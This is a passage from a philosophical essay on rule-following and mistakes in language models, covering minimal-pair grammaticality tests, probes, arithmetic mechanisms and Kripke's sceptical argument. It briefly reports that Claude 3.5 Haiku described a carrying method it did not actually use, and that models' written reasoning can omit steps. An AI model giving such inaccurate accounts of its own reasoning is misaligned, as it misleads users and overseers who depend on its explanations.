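
Researchers usually test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect that makes one grammatical and the other not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Critics doubt that passing shows much. In 2023 the linguist Roni Katzir wrote that the distinction between likely and grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models.

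Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, accuse users of the method of holding people and models to different standards. They had earlier found that three models, when asked to judge sentences, performed almost at chance and gave unstable answers. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to another. The critics argue that if probability reveals grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

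Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with perfect knowledge of grammar would fail the threshold test. They imagine a speaker who has a message, m, and either puts it into words correctly (g = 1) or makes an error (g = 0). The probability of a string, s, is then a sum over every message and both values of g:

P(s) = the sum, over all m and g, of P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability that someone wants to convey the message m. P(g | m) is the probability that they word it with or without an error, depending on g, and P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s. For simplicity, each message has exactly one correct wording, so two ways to phrase the same thing count as two messages. A string is grammatical if it is the correct wording of some message, and ungrammatical otherwise.

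They also need a model of errors. They assume that an incorrect wording is usually close to the correct one. Each error has a small probability, r, and could take any of K forms, so each additional error multiplies the probability of a particular string by about r ÷ K. If we ignore other messages that could lead to the same string, this gives two approximations:

P(correct wording) ≈ P(m)

P(a wording with one error) ≈ (r ÷ K) × P(m)

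If r is 0.01 and K is 10, a particular one-error wording is about a thousandth as probable as the correct one. If a common message has a probability of one in a million, a one-error version of it has a probability of about one in a billion. A correctly worded rare message with a probability of one in ten billion is only about a tenth as probable as that one-error version.

Their own example uses eight strings, formed by combining "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". In GPT-2, these three were more probable on average than the other five. But the grammatical "The moons emerge" was less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people talk about one moon far more often than several.

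The approach also explains why the two sentences in a fair minimal pair must convey the same message. A model might assign a higher probability to "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself" because sentences about "he" are much more common than sentences about Cordelia. This wouldn't show that the model has failed to learn the rule for reflexive pronouns, because the two sentences convey different messages.

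### Three predictions and 280,000 sentence pairs

Hu and colleagues derive three predictions from their framework:

- Across minimal pairs, the log-probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should rise and fall together, because the two sentences in a pair share a message. The correlation should be weaker when their meanings are less alike.
- Within pairs, a larger difference in log-probability should go with a larger difference in how acceptable people find the sentences. This correlation should also weaken as the meanings diverge.
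- If we put all the sentences in one pool, probability may separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical ones poorly.

They tested these predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using GPT-2 and a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters for English and two smaller models for Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally fell as their meanings diverged. Differences in probability also matched differences in human ratings, which came from earlier studies of sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook. This match weakened as predicted in English, but not clearly in Chinese, which had far fewer rated sentences.

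For the third prediction, they measured separation by AUC, short for "area under the curve". If we pick one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence at random, the AUC is the probability that the grammatical one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. A small invented example shows how AUC differs from accuracy on minimal pairs:

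| Message | Log-probability of the correct sentence | Log-probability of the sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | −10 | −15 |
| Rare | −20 | −25 |

The correct sentence scores higher in both minimal pairs, so accuracy is 100 percent. For the AUC, we compare each correct sentence with each incorrect one. The correct sentence scores higher in three of these four comparisons, but the correct version of the rare message (−20) scores below the incorrect version of the common one (−15). The AUC is therefore 0.75, and no threshold separates the two columns.

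In the real data, the AUC never exceeded 0.75. Besides raw probability, Hu and colleagues tried four adjusted scores. The two most successful were the average log-probability per token and a version that also corrects for word frequency, but neither separated the sentences well. On minimal pairs, however, the models were right about 80 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues found even weaker separation in other languages. Using the average log-probability per token from four Llama and Gemma models, they got AUCs of 0.44 to 0.66 across six languages. In Russian, the AUC was below 0.5 for all four models, so unacceptable sentences tended to be more probable than acceptable ones. Accuracy on minimal pairs was 75 to 86 percent in Dutch but only 59 to 65 percent in Chinese, so a well-matched comparison doesn't guarantee high accuracy.

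Language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet they often give ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than grammatical ones. Hu and colleagues find this counterintuitive, but their framework suggests that it happens because the share of sampled sentences that are grammatical depends on the total probability of all grammatical sentences, not on the probability of each one. If the error rate is 1 percent, about 99 percent of samples will be grammatical, even if some ungrammatical sentences are more probable than some grammatical ones. A model can therefore produce permitted outputs nearly all the time even though no probability threshold separates them from excluded ones.

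### Improbable for other reasons

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, continue the dispute with a different kind of comparison. They tested eight models on 50 sentences, changing the ending of each in four ways. One sentence began "John was craving a glass of" and had these endings:

| Ending | What is unusual about it |
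|---|---|
| cold water | Nothing |
| cold beer | A less frequent phrase, but perfectly ordinary |
| water cold | Wrong word order |
| cold tears | A strange thing to want to drink |
| cold laptops | Not something anyone can drink |

In all eight models, endings like "cold laptops" were less probable than the ungrammatical endings, which had the wrong word order. Strange endings like "cold tears" were also less probable than the ungrammatical ones in one model, and there was no significant difference in the other seven. If low probability were a distinctive sign of bad grammar, the ungrammatical endings should have been the least probable.

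Leivada and colleagues compare using probability to detect bad grammar with using facial expressions to detect too much salt. A diner may grimace at an oversalted dish, but also at one with too much oregano. This is a good argument against a fixed probability threshold, but it doesn't refute Hu and colleagues, whose framework also predicts that grammatical strings can have low probability. For example, "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical but improbable, because almost nobody wants to convey that message.

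They also argue that when bad grammar is the only thing wrong with the sentences in a test, low probability will inevitably tend to coincide with it. This claim is too strong, because a model that had learned nothing about subject-verb agreement would choose the right verb only about half the time, however well researchers matched the pairs. An accuracy of 80 percent is evidence that the models are sensitive to grammatical form, but it doesn't let us decide from a sentence's probability alone whether the sentence is permitted.

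Probability does no better at separating possible from impossible events. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) reports that under certain conditions every model tested did worse than chance. The models gave higher probability to sentences like "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to ones like "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer". Of the two, only an explorer could conceivably give a parking ticket, but brakes are more closely related to cars.

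A model might still represent a boundary internally even if its output probabilities don't show one. Wang and colleagues look for such a boundary in the network's internal states, as does *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026). That question belongs under the view that the rule lies in the mechanism.

### The assumption of a single grammar

Hu and colleagues assume that the text comes from one grammar plus occasional errors, that most messages are expressed grammatically, and that the error rate is roughly the same for all messages. These assumptions are reasonable for working out what minimal pairs can measure, but they mean that the framework can't be used to determine whether a model follows one rule with occasional errors or a mixture of rules.

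All three predictions can hold even when nobody has made an error. Suppose that 99 percent of the sentences in a body of text follow standard English, and the other 1 percent come from speakers of a dialect in which "The moons emerges" is correct. The dialect version of each message is then about a hundredth as probable as the standard version. The log-probabilities in each pair will rise and fall together, because they always differ by about the same amount. If all the sentences are pooled, dialect versions of common messages will be more probable than standard versions of rare ones. Raters who speak standard English will probably give the dialect sentences lower ratings, especially those with forms they seldom hear.

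The South Harlem speakers in Labov's study who said "he tired" were following a systematic pattern, but a framework built on standard English would have to set g = 0 for that sentence and count it as a mistake. Each grammar has its own boundary, so one grammar can permit a sentence that another excludes.

The same ambiguity affects our model's answers to 68 + 57. If the model's only rule is addition, then 5 is excluded, and its probability of 0.03 is the rate at which the model gives that answer by mistake. If the model instead follows quus 3 percent of the time, then 5 is permitted on exactly those occasions.

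## The view that the rule lies in the mechanism behind the outputs

Two networks could give 125, 115 and 5 the same probabilities but produce them in different ways. One might add the digits and sometimes fail to carry, while the other might have memorised the answers to thousands of sums, including a few wrong ones. The views based on the most probable output, the whole distribution and the boundary depend only on probabilities, so they don't distinguish the two networks. On the mechanism view, the rule is the procedure that the network's parts carry out, and a slip is an output produced when something interferes with that procedure.

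This view gives a natural account of Smith, who answers 28 to 19 + 19. Smith is adding badly if Smith's procedure includes a carrying step that something keeps blocking, but is following a different rule if the procedure has no such step.

### Competence and performance

Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguishes competence (what speakers know) from performance (what they do). In English, one clause can go inside another, as in "The rat the cat bit died". Doing this twice gives "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which most people can't follow at first hearing. On Chomsky's account, their grammar permits the sentence, but they can't hold enough of it in memory to understand it. With a pencil and enough time, they can work out which animal bit which.

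Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used the distinction to ask when a machine's strange errors reflect a deep difference from human abilities and when they are only superficial. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, then restated it for language models without the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers readily discount a model's successes but seldom discount its failures. A competent model might fail for several reasons:

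- The task may demand something besides the ability under test. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the example of counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters.
- The model may not get enough computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks".
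- Another process in the network may interfere with the one that solves the problem.

The distinction can become an excuse for any failure, since we can always blame an unknown interference. Millière and Rathkopf guard against this by counting a failure against the model's competence only if its cause lies in the parts that explain the model's successes. Millière also argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that we should treat people and models alike. If we excuse human errors as mere performance, we can't demand near-perfect accuracy from a network before we credit it with the same competence.

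Locating the rule in a part of the network also helps with an objection from Handfield and Bird, who denied that a lasting feature of a person can mask that person's disposition. A permanent source of interference can be inside the network but outside the part that adds. But we then face a new form of Guardo's question, which is why the part that adds should determine the rule and not the part that interferes with it.

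The definition of competence doesn't supply that reason, since it already refers to a standard of success. A network that can add probably also has the capacity to give the sum minus ten. We can't tell from its capacities alone which of these two standards applies, and so whether 115 is a mistake.

### A hundred habits or twenty

W. V. Quine raised a similar difficulty for Chomsky in 1970. Many sets of rules can describe a speaker's behaviour equally well, and the speaker usually can't state any of them, so it is unclear what makes one set the rules that guide the speaker. The philosopher Gareth Evans gave an influential answer in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), using a language of 100 sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates, as in "Anna sings".

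A speaker who understands all 100 sentences that can be made from ten names and ten predicates might have 100 separate habits. Or the speaker might have 20 states, one for each name and one for each predicate, and combine them. The behaviour would be the same, but the speaker would learn and lose sentences differently. Suppose the speaker hears an eleventh name for the first time in "Lena sings". A speaker who combines states can then use "Lena" with the other nine predicates too, while a speaker with separate habits has learned only that one sentence.

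Likewise, if an injury destroys the state for "Anna", the speaker loses the ten sentences about Anna and keeps the other 90. If the speaker instead had a separate habit for each sentence and lost ten at random, the chance that all ten would share a name or a predicate would be about 1 in 870 billion. This pattern of loss would therefore be strong evidence for shared states.

Martin Davies developed this idea into a theory of tacit knowledge, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models. Tacit knowledge of a rule requires more than conforming to it, but doesn't require the rule to be written down in the system. Davies's main condition is that cases that follow a common pattern must have a common cause. For example, suppose a network completes many different sentences about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". It has tacit knowledge of the tower's location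 if one component helps to produce all these answers, but not if it has memorised each sentence separately.

Davies himself thought neural networks would fail a further condition, which requires the inputs covered by a rule to share some physical property that engages the common cause. Networks represent "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single pattern of activity marks every input about coffee. Budding replies that the patterns needn't be identical, because language models represent similar words by similar lists of numbers, and this similarity may be enough to engage the same mechanism. I find this reply plausible, since a lock can accept keys that differ slightly, but we would have to check each network to see whether the same mechanism handles all the cases.

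### Damaging one component

Davies's condition suggests an experiment in which we change one component and see which answers change. For addition, we can predict the result. Of the 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, 4,500 have last digits that add up to 10 or more, so schoolchildren would carry a 1 to the tens. If a single component does this carrying, disabling it should make all 4,500 answers too low by 10, turning 125 into 115 and 38 into 28, and leave the other 5,500 unchanged. Disabling one memorised answer should change only that answer.

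The experiment could also distinguish plus from quus. A network that computes quus by adding and then checking for numbers of 57 or more needs a component to do the checking. At least one number is that large in 6,751 of the pairs, and disabling the component should change the answer from 5 to the correct sum in all of them. We could find such a component even if nobody had ever asked the network about a number above 56. This is the main attraction of the mechanism view, because past answers to questions about numbers below 57 could never show which of the two functions the network computes.

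Disabling a component doesn't always reveal whether it contains the rule. Disabling the part that reads digits would ruin every sum, but it would also ruin the network's handling of telephone numbers and dates, so the failed sums wouldn't show that this part contains the rule for addition. And if a network has two copies of a component, disabling one may change nothing, even if both contain the rule.

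Budding's main evidence comes from Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 changed facts stored in a language model. They scrambled the network's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered the weights in one of these layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to sentences worded differently. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. One reason for caution is that an edit can override several causes at once, so its success doesn't prove that the original answers had a single cause.

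### How networks add

The clearest example of a rule inside a network comes from a very small one. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add numbers from 0 to 112 on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 68 + 57 is 12, because 125 is 12 more than 113. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got these right but failed on the rest, and much later it got nearly all of the others right too.

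By examining the weights and internal activity, Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and uses trigonometric identities to add the angles. It then scores every possible answer c to a + b:

score of c = the sum, over several values of k, of cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

Each k is a speed at which the angle turns as the number grows. A cosine is at most 1, and all the cosines equal 1 when c is the correct answer. One speed barely separates the correct answer from its neighbors. With k = 1, the correct answer, 12, scores 1 and 13 scores 0.998. If we add a second speed, k = 50, the total for 12 is 2 and the total for 13 is about 0.06. The main network in the study used five speeds.

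It also passed a version of the damage test. Removing any of these five speeds from the network's calculations made its answers worse, but removing the others did not. The network therefore uses the same five speeds for all 12,769 sums, including the 70 percent it never saw in training.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, the network had already formed the general method while memorised answers still spoiled its results on new sums. Its performance recovered only after a later "cleanup" removed the memorised material. On the mechanism view, the wrong answers in between could be slips from a rule the network already contained, even if they outnumbered the right ones. Millière and Rathkopf also cite Zhong and colleagues (2023), who found that a fully trained network can contain several methods for this task at once, and a cruder one may interfere with a better one.

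Language models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text have messier mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues traced how several of them, including a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, answer short arithmetic problems. They found that the models use a collection of simple heuristics rather than one general procedure or a table of memorised answers. For instance, one neuron responds to problems whose results lie between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders or to patterns in the digits. No single neuron identifies the answer, but together they usually give it the highest score. Switching off the neurons whose heuristics fit a problem reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important neurons.

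This doesn't fit either of Evans's alternatives. Each heuristic covers many sums, so the network doesn't have a separate habit for each sum, but no heuristic covers them all. Suppose one component favours answers from 120 to 129 and another favours answers ending in 5. Together they pick out 125. Disabling the second would disturb the 1,000 pairs whose sums end in 5 and leave the other 9,000 unaffected, so the damage test would reveal a regularity narrower than addition.

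Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. To add 36 and 59, the model used two pathways in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the mechanism it had used. The component for 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contained no written sum, such as a citation in which the year of publication follows from the journal's volume number. This component is the sort of common cause Davies asks for, one that operates across texts that look nothing alike.

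We have been treating the answer 115 to 68 + 57 as a dropped carry, but a network that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku could also give 115 because its last-digit pathway was right and its estimate of the sum's size was too low. A dropped carry always makes the answer too low, and only in sums that require carrying. A poor estimate could also produce 135, or give 105 for 62 + 53, which needs no carrying. So the same wrong answer may come from different procedures, and we can look for the difference in the network's other errors.

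Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network can be competent at addition even if it doesn't add as people do. In their view, it must have a general strategy that works for new cases, which a giant table of memorised sums would not provide. This is a reasonable answer to Guardo's question of why the adding part should take priority over the part that interferes with it. But generality comes in degrees, and a collection of heuristics lies somewhere between a table and a fully general strategy. Generality also doesn't determine whether a network follows the rule for addition or for addition without carrying, since a simple procedure for either would work for numbers of any length.

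The description of a mechanism can also depend on how it is studied. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three medium-sized language models and found that they represent numbers along a helix. Position along the helix gives a number's size, and position around it gives information such as the last digit. On their account, the models add by rotating these representations, much as the small network does. This may be compatible with the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in models of the same kind, because the heuristics describe individual neurons and the helix describes what many neurons do together. But the helix account suggests that the network follows a single rule rather than the mixture suggested by the heuristics.

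### Grammaticality apart from probability

Grammar is a useful comparison because no probability threshold separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but a language model might still represent the distinction internally. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, published in July 2026, Jane Li and Najoung Kim looked for such a representation in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a probe, a simple program meant to read a property off a network's internal activity.

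A network represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Li and Kim averaged the points for a set of grammatical sentences and those for a set of ungrammatical ones, then took the direction from the ungrammatical average to the grammatical one. Their probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its point lies far enough in that direction. This method is so simple that the probe can hardly be doing the grammatical analysis itself.

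They built probes from example sentences in linguistics articles and a textbook, then tested them on 67 sets of sentences, each covering a different grammatical contrast. They counted a probe as successful on a set if it beat probes built with shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points. Probes for the smallest model succeeded on 13 percent of the sets, and probes for the largest Qwen model succeeded on 94 percent. In a further experiment, probes built from one type of error often detected quite different types. The probes could detect an error at the word where it occurred, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump", but not at the word before it.

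Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable, so the probes might have been detecting probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim tested this by building probes from grammatical examples in the least probable fifth of the sentences and ungrammatical examples in the most probable fifth. A probe that detected probability would then misclassify new sentences, or at best do no better than chance. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points, and in some models accuracy rose.

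They also checked whether the probes were just detecting odd sentences. Probes built from plausible sentences were on average only about 1 point less accurate on implausible ones, such as those that pair a verb with the wrong kind of noun. Removing the part of the direction that grammaticality shared with properties such as plausibility and truth also made little difference.

This is good evidence that the models represent something close to grammaticality and distinct from probability. It also partly answers Brandom's worry about gerrymandering. A researcher can divide any set of sentences in countless ways, but an arbitrary division wouldn't carry over to new sentences and new types of error, as this one did. The boundary is far from sharp, though. In the five models with the strongest results, successful probes were right about two-thirds of the time on English sentences, compared with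 half the time for guessing.

A more serious problem for the mechanism view is that a probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. A thermometer on a car's engine can indicate how fast the car has been going without controlling its speed. Li and Kim say that the mechanism that places a sentence on one side of the boundary is still unknown, and they have not yet established a causal link between the boundary and how the network handles sentence structure. They also think some of this information may not affect the output probabilities. Other probes similarly suggest that a model can encode an answer it doesn't give. Davies's condition requires a common cause of the outputs, so these results alone don't show tacit knowledge of grammar.

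### How much of a model researchers can explain

The mechanism behind most of what a large language model does is still unknown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but that over the past year it has moved towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This work includes monitoring models' internal activity and investigating the causes of bad behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

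One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. The written reasoning may leave out steps that matter, so anyone trying to identify a model's rule has more need to examine its internals.

Cammarata is more hopeful about a full explanation, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable. Researchers had come to believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, largely because of evidence from an early image model. Cammarata thinks they misread this evidence, and reports that ordinary improvements to that model's design make 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Even if this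 is right, a full explanation also requires knowing how neurons combine to produce an answer. Nikankin and colleagues had to work this out even though they could interpret individual neurons.

### Kripke on machines

Kripke argued that even a complete explanation of a network, covering every multiplication, wouldn't tell us which rule it follows. He considered the suggestion that a person means addition because they are, or could build, a machine that adds.

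If the machine's program is a set of written instructions, the sceptic can interpret those instructions deviantly too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kripke makes the same point about a general rule "engraved on my mind as on a slate". If the program is instead the physical machine itself, there are two problems. A machine is finite, so it can accept only some of the infinitely many pairs of numbers. It can also malfunction. If a gear slips, for example, an adding machine may print 115 instead of 125 for 68 + 57.

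We call this a malfunction because the designer wanted a machine that adds. But another designer might have wanted a machine that prints 115 here and used the slipping gear to achieve it. The two machines could be physically identical, though only one would be broken. Kripke concluded that the physical facts about a machine don't determine which program it is running.

The problem affects the damage test as well. When we disable the carrying component and get 115, we say that we have damaged an adding network. Someone else could say that we have repaired a network meant to add without carrying. The experiment shows which answers depend on the component, and this result fits both descriptions.

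Edward Stabler replied in 1987 that the usual account of computation needs only a small extra condition. On his account, a physical system computes a function if it *would* give the function's values if it operated normally for long enough. This covers both finite and broken machines, but it depends on what "normally" means. If it means without slipping gears, we need to justify excluding slipping gears without appealing to addition. Warren's account of normal conditions had the same problem.

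Simon Blackburn has a separate answer to the problem of finite machines. A glass is disposed to break on a distant star, even though it could never get there intact. Similarly, a person's answer to an impossibly long sum is the one they would reach by repeating the steps they already use. Boghossian objects that the glass on the distant star would be the same glass, whereas a person who could handle such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain, the same person might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean they have a hidden talent for chess now.

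A network that adds one column at a time is in a better position than Boghossian's person, at least for fairly long sums. If the same components handle every column, we can add more columns without changing the weights, up to the network's maximum input length. The networks that estimate the size of the whole answer have no such repeated step, so their mechanism doesn't settle what they would do with longer numbers.

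Another reply is that a mechanism's history determines what counts as a malfunction. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan hold that a heart is for pumping blood because earlier hearts survived by pumping it, so a heart that stops is malfunctioning, whatever anyone intended. Training could play a similar role for a network. If training preserved the carrying component because it helped to produce correct digits, then a dropped carry is a malfunction, and the answer 115 is a slip.

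I think this is the best reply, and it works well for cases like the small network that adds on a clock, where every answer in the training data was correct. It is weaker for language models. They learn from text in which people sometimes forget to carry, so training may have preserved a component *because* it predicts 115. The training data are also finite, so every component that helped with them would have helped just as much whether its function was to match addition or a version of quus that differs from addition only on sums that don't appear in the data.

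The mechanism view therefore meets some of Kripke's demands better than others. If a network has no component that checks for numbers of 57 or more, and the same parts handle numbers on both sides of that threshold, that counts against ordinary quus. But when a mechanism sometimes produces 115, we can't tell from the mechanism alone whether that answer is a failure. Kripke's designer can tell us, because the designer wanted a machine that adds. Nobody designed the addition circuits of a language model, but developers trained the model to give correct sums, and they and its users treat 115 as an error. If this is what makes 115 an error, the standard comes from people outside the network.

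## The view that the rule lies in a practice of correction

On the practice view, a standard exists only where people treat some performances as correct and others as incorrect, so nothing about a single system, including its probabilities and internal mechanism, makes any of its outputs a mistake. When our model answers 68 + 57 with 115, the answer is a mistake because people who ask for sums reject it.

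Whether 115 is a mistake depends on the purpose of the question, not on the probability of the answer. If further training raised the probability of 115 from 0.07 to 0.60, 115 would become the model's most probable answer to 68 + 57 and would still be a mistake. But if a teacher preparing a lesson on carrying asked what a careless pupil would answer, 115 would be right and 125 would be wrong.

The view leaves room for research on mechanisms because, as Barman and colleagues point out, a practice can determine which answers count as correct without showing what capacity produces them.

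### Kripke's sceptical solution

Kripke accepts the sceptic's claim that no fact about Jones makes it true that Jones means addition by "+", but he denies that "+" is therefore meaningless. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asks when people may appropriately assert "Jones means addition" and what use the practice of asserting it has in their lives, instead of asking what would make the sentence true.

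Kripke thinks people may assert that Jones means addition by "plus" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. This practice is useful because people rely on each other's answers. For example, a customer who hands a grocer a slip marked "five red apples" needs the grocer to count the same way.

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kripke also separates two kinds of wrong answer. Jones can make computational mistakes and still count as adding, provided that his answers seem to agree with ours in procedure, but he must not often give bizarre answers, such as 5 for 68 + 57. Our model gives wrong answers of both kinds, since 115 fits our procedure except for the carry, while 5 resembles no step in it. If the model answered 5 often enough, we would lose our justification for saying that it adds. Kripke doesn't specify how often that is,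 so his test doesn't settle whether a rate of 3 percent is too high.

Critics have asked why the test has to mention a community. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) proposes a rough alternative, that we may say Jones means addition if he has answered most problems so far with the sum. This condition mentions only Jones. Kripke can't object that it takes sums for granted, because his sceptic never doubted that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. An evaluator who scores a model against a list of correct sums applies much the same condition.

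Another objection is that Kripke's account is incoherent, because if there are no facts about who complies with a rule, there are none about who complies with his conditions for asserting that Jones means addition. George Wilson defends Kripke by reading him as rejecting only one conception of such facts, on which speakers must pick out a standard before their words can have a meaning. Wilson proposes instead that what we mean gets settled over time.

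### Brandom on assessment

Robert Brandom argues that norms are implicit in what people do when they assess one another. In his view, norms can't all be explicit rules, because people would need a further rule to apply each one correctly, and so on without end. They also can't be only regularities in behaviour, because any act fits some suitably gerrymandered regularity and would therefore fit some norm.

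Brandom calls this assessment scorekeeping. Someone who asserts that 68 + 57 is 125 undertakes a commitment, and listeners also hold the speaker to what follows from it, such as that the total is more than 100. They may ask for reasons, and if the speaker shows the column addition, they will probably treat the speaker as entitled to the claim. A speaker who then says the total is 115 has two incompatible commitments and must give one up.

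The dilemma may arise again for the assessments themselves. If a listener's rejection of 115 is only a reaction, such reactions form another regularity, and if it is a correct reaction, something has to make it correct. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that Brandom does not escape the dilemma. *Implicit Norms* defends Brandom by reinterpreting the role of sanctions and reading his account as expressivist. On an expressivist reading, people who call an answer correct are endorsing it rather than describing anyone's reactions.

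### Following the rule or only answering to it

A clock that runs five minutes slow is wrong by our standard, but it isn't trying to follow a rule about the time. Boghossian describes rule-following, in the ordinary sense, as an intentional attempt to bring one's behaviour into line with a rule one has grasped. The model's answer of 115 can likewise be a mistake even if the model makes no such attempt.

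Enzo Fenoglio argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that models are only measured against the rule, and that humans alone enforce correctness and bear responsibility for what they do with a model's output. To take part in the practice of correction, a system would have to be in a position where others could challenge and sanction it, and where losing its entitlements would have consequences for it. Because this criterion concerns position, no test of behaviour could show that a model meets it. Fenoglio likewise holds that conventions that emerge among interacting models become norms only when humans treat them as norms. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system such a position.

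This means that no new result about what models can do could refute the claim, but it also makes the claim hard to check. We rely largely on how a child responds to correction to decide whether the child has joined in the practice of adding. Fenoglio could reply that a child who keeps getting sums wrong loses other people's trust and has to bear the consequences, whereas a model loses nothing.

*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) treats participation in norms as a matter of degree. It agrees that the language systems of its day merely conformed to norms, because developers optimised them for accuracy. But it says a system would partly participate if it kept a coherent set of norms, explained itself by them and reacted to corrections. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) is also more accommodating than Fenoglio. It suggests that participants in a practice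 experience norms where an outside observer can describe dispositions of the practice itself. If so, having only dispositions would not be enough to exclude a model from the practice.

Kripke's treatment of isolated people suggests another answer. He allows us to say that a Robinson Crusoe, alone since birth, follows rules, but thinks that in saying so we take Crusoe into our community and apply our criteria to him. We could do the same with a model, and it would then follow the rule for addition in the only sense that Kripke thinks anyone does. Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, objects to this, using Michael Dummett's example of such a Crusoe who finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes. Blackburn argues that this Crusoe would have been following rules whatever anyone thought about him, because he had a technique that worked.

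Researchers can test whether models react to corrections, as *Norm Participation Grounds Language* requires. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed language-model agents in a debating community with invented norms about who could take part. The agents could not have met these norms in training, so they had to infer them from how the community enforced them. Standard agents failed to learn the norms even when doing so would have made their answers more accurate. Wynn and colleagues then added components designed to infer norms, and the results depended heavily on the style of norm and on the model that ran the component. These agents were therefore poor at joining an unfamiliar practice, but the experiment is less informative about addition, which models meet constantly in training.

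### When the whole community is wrong

Communities make mistakes too. Boghossian imagines a cow that looks very like a horse on a dark night. One person might call it a "horse", and so might 17,000 similar people. If the correct use of "horse" is whatever the community is disposed to call a horse, none of them has made a mistake, and the word means something like "horse or horsey-looking cow". This is the argument from error again, applied to a group instead of Smith. Boghossian is arguing against a view that Crispin Wright set out in 1980, on which the community itself has no standard to meet.

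A larger group removes scattered errors but not a mistake that most of its members share, and the same is true of majority voting over a model's samples. For example, when people add 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10 in their heads, a familiar puzzle, many get 5,000, though the total is 4,100.

Blackburn makes the same point by comparing a community with an orchestra. If most of the players are sounding notes from the chord of C major, a player who hits C sharp is wrong, because the standard is harmony with the others. Judgments are different, because if everyone else suddenly said that 57 + 68 is 5, a person who still said 125 would be right.

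Kripke can reply that he does not offer communal agreement as the fact that makes an answer correct. He describes when people are justified in saying that someone means addition, and this doesn't imply that 5,000 is the total whenever most people say so. The reply works, but it leaves him with an account of when we call an answer a mistake and no explanation of what makes it one.

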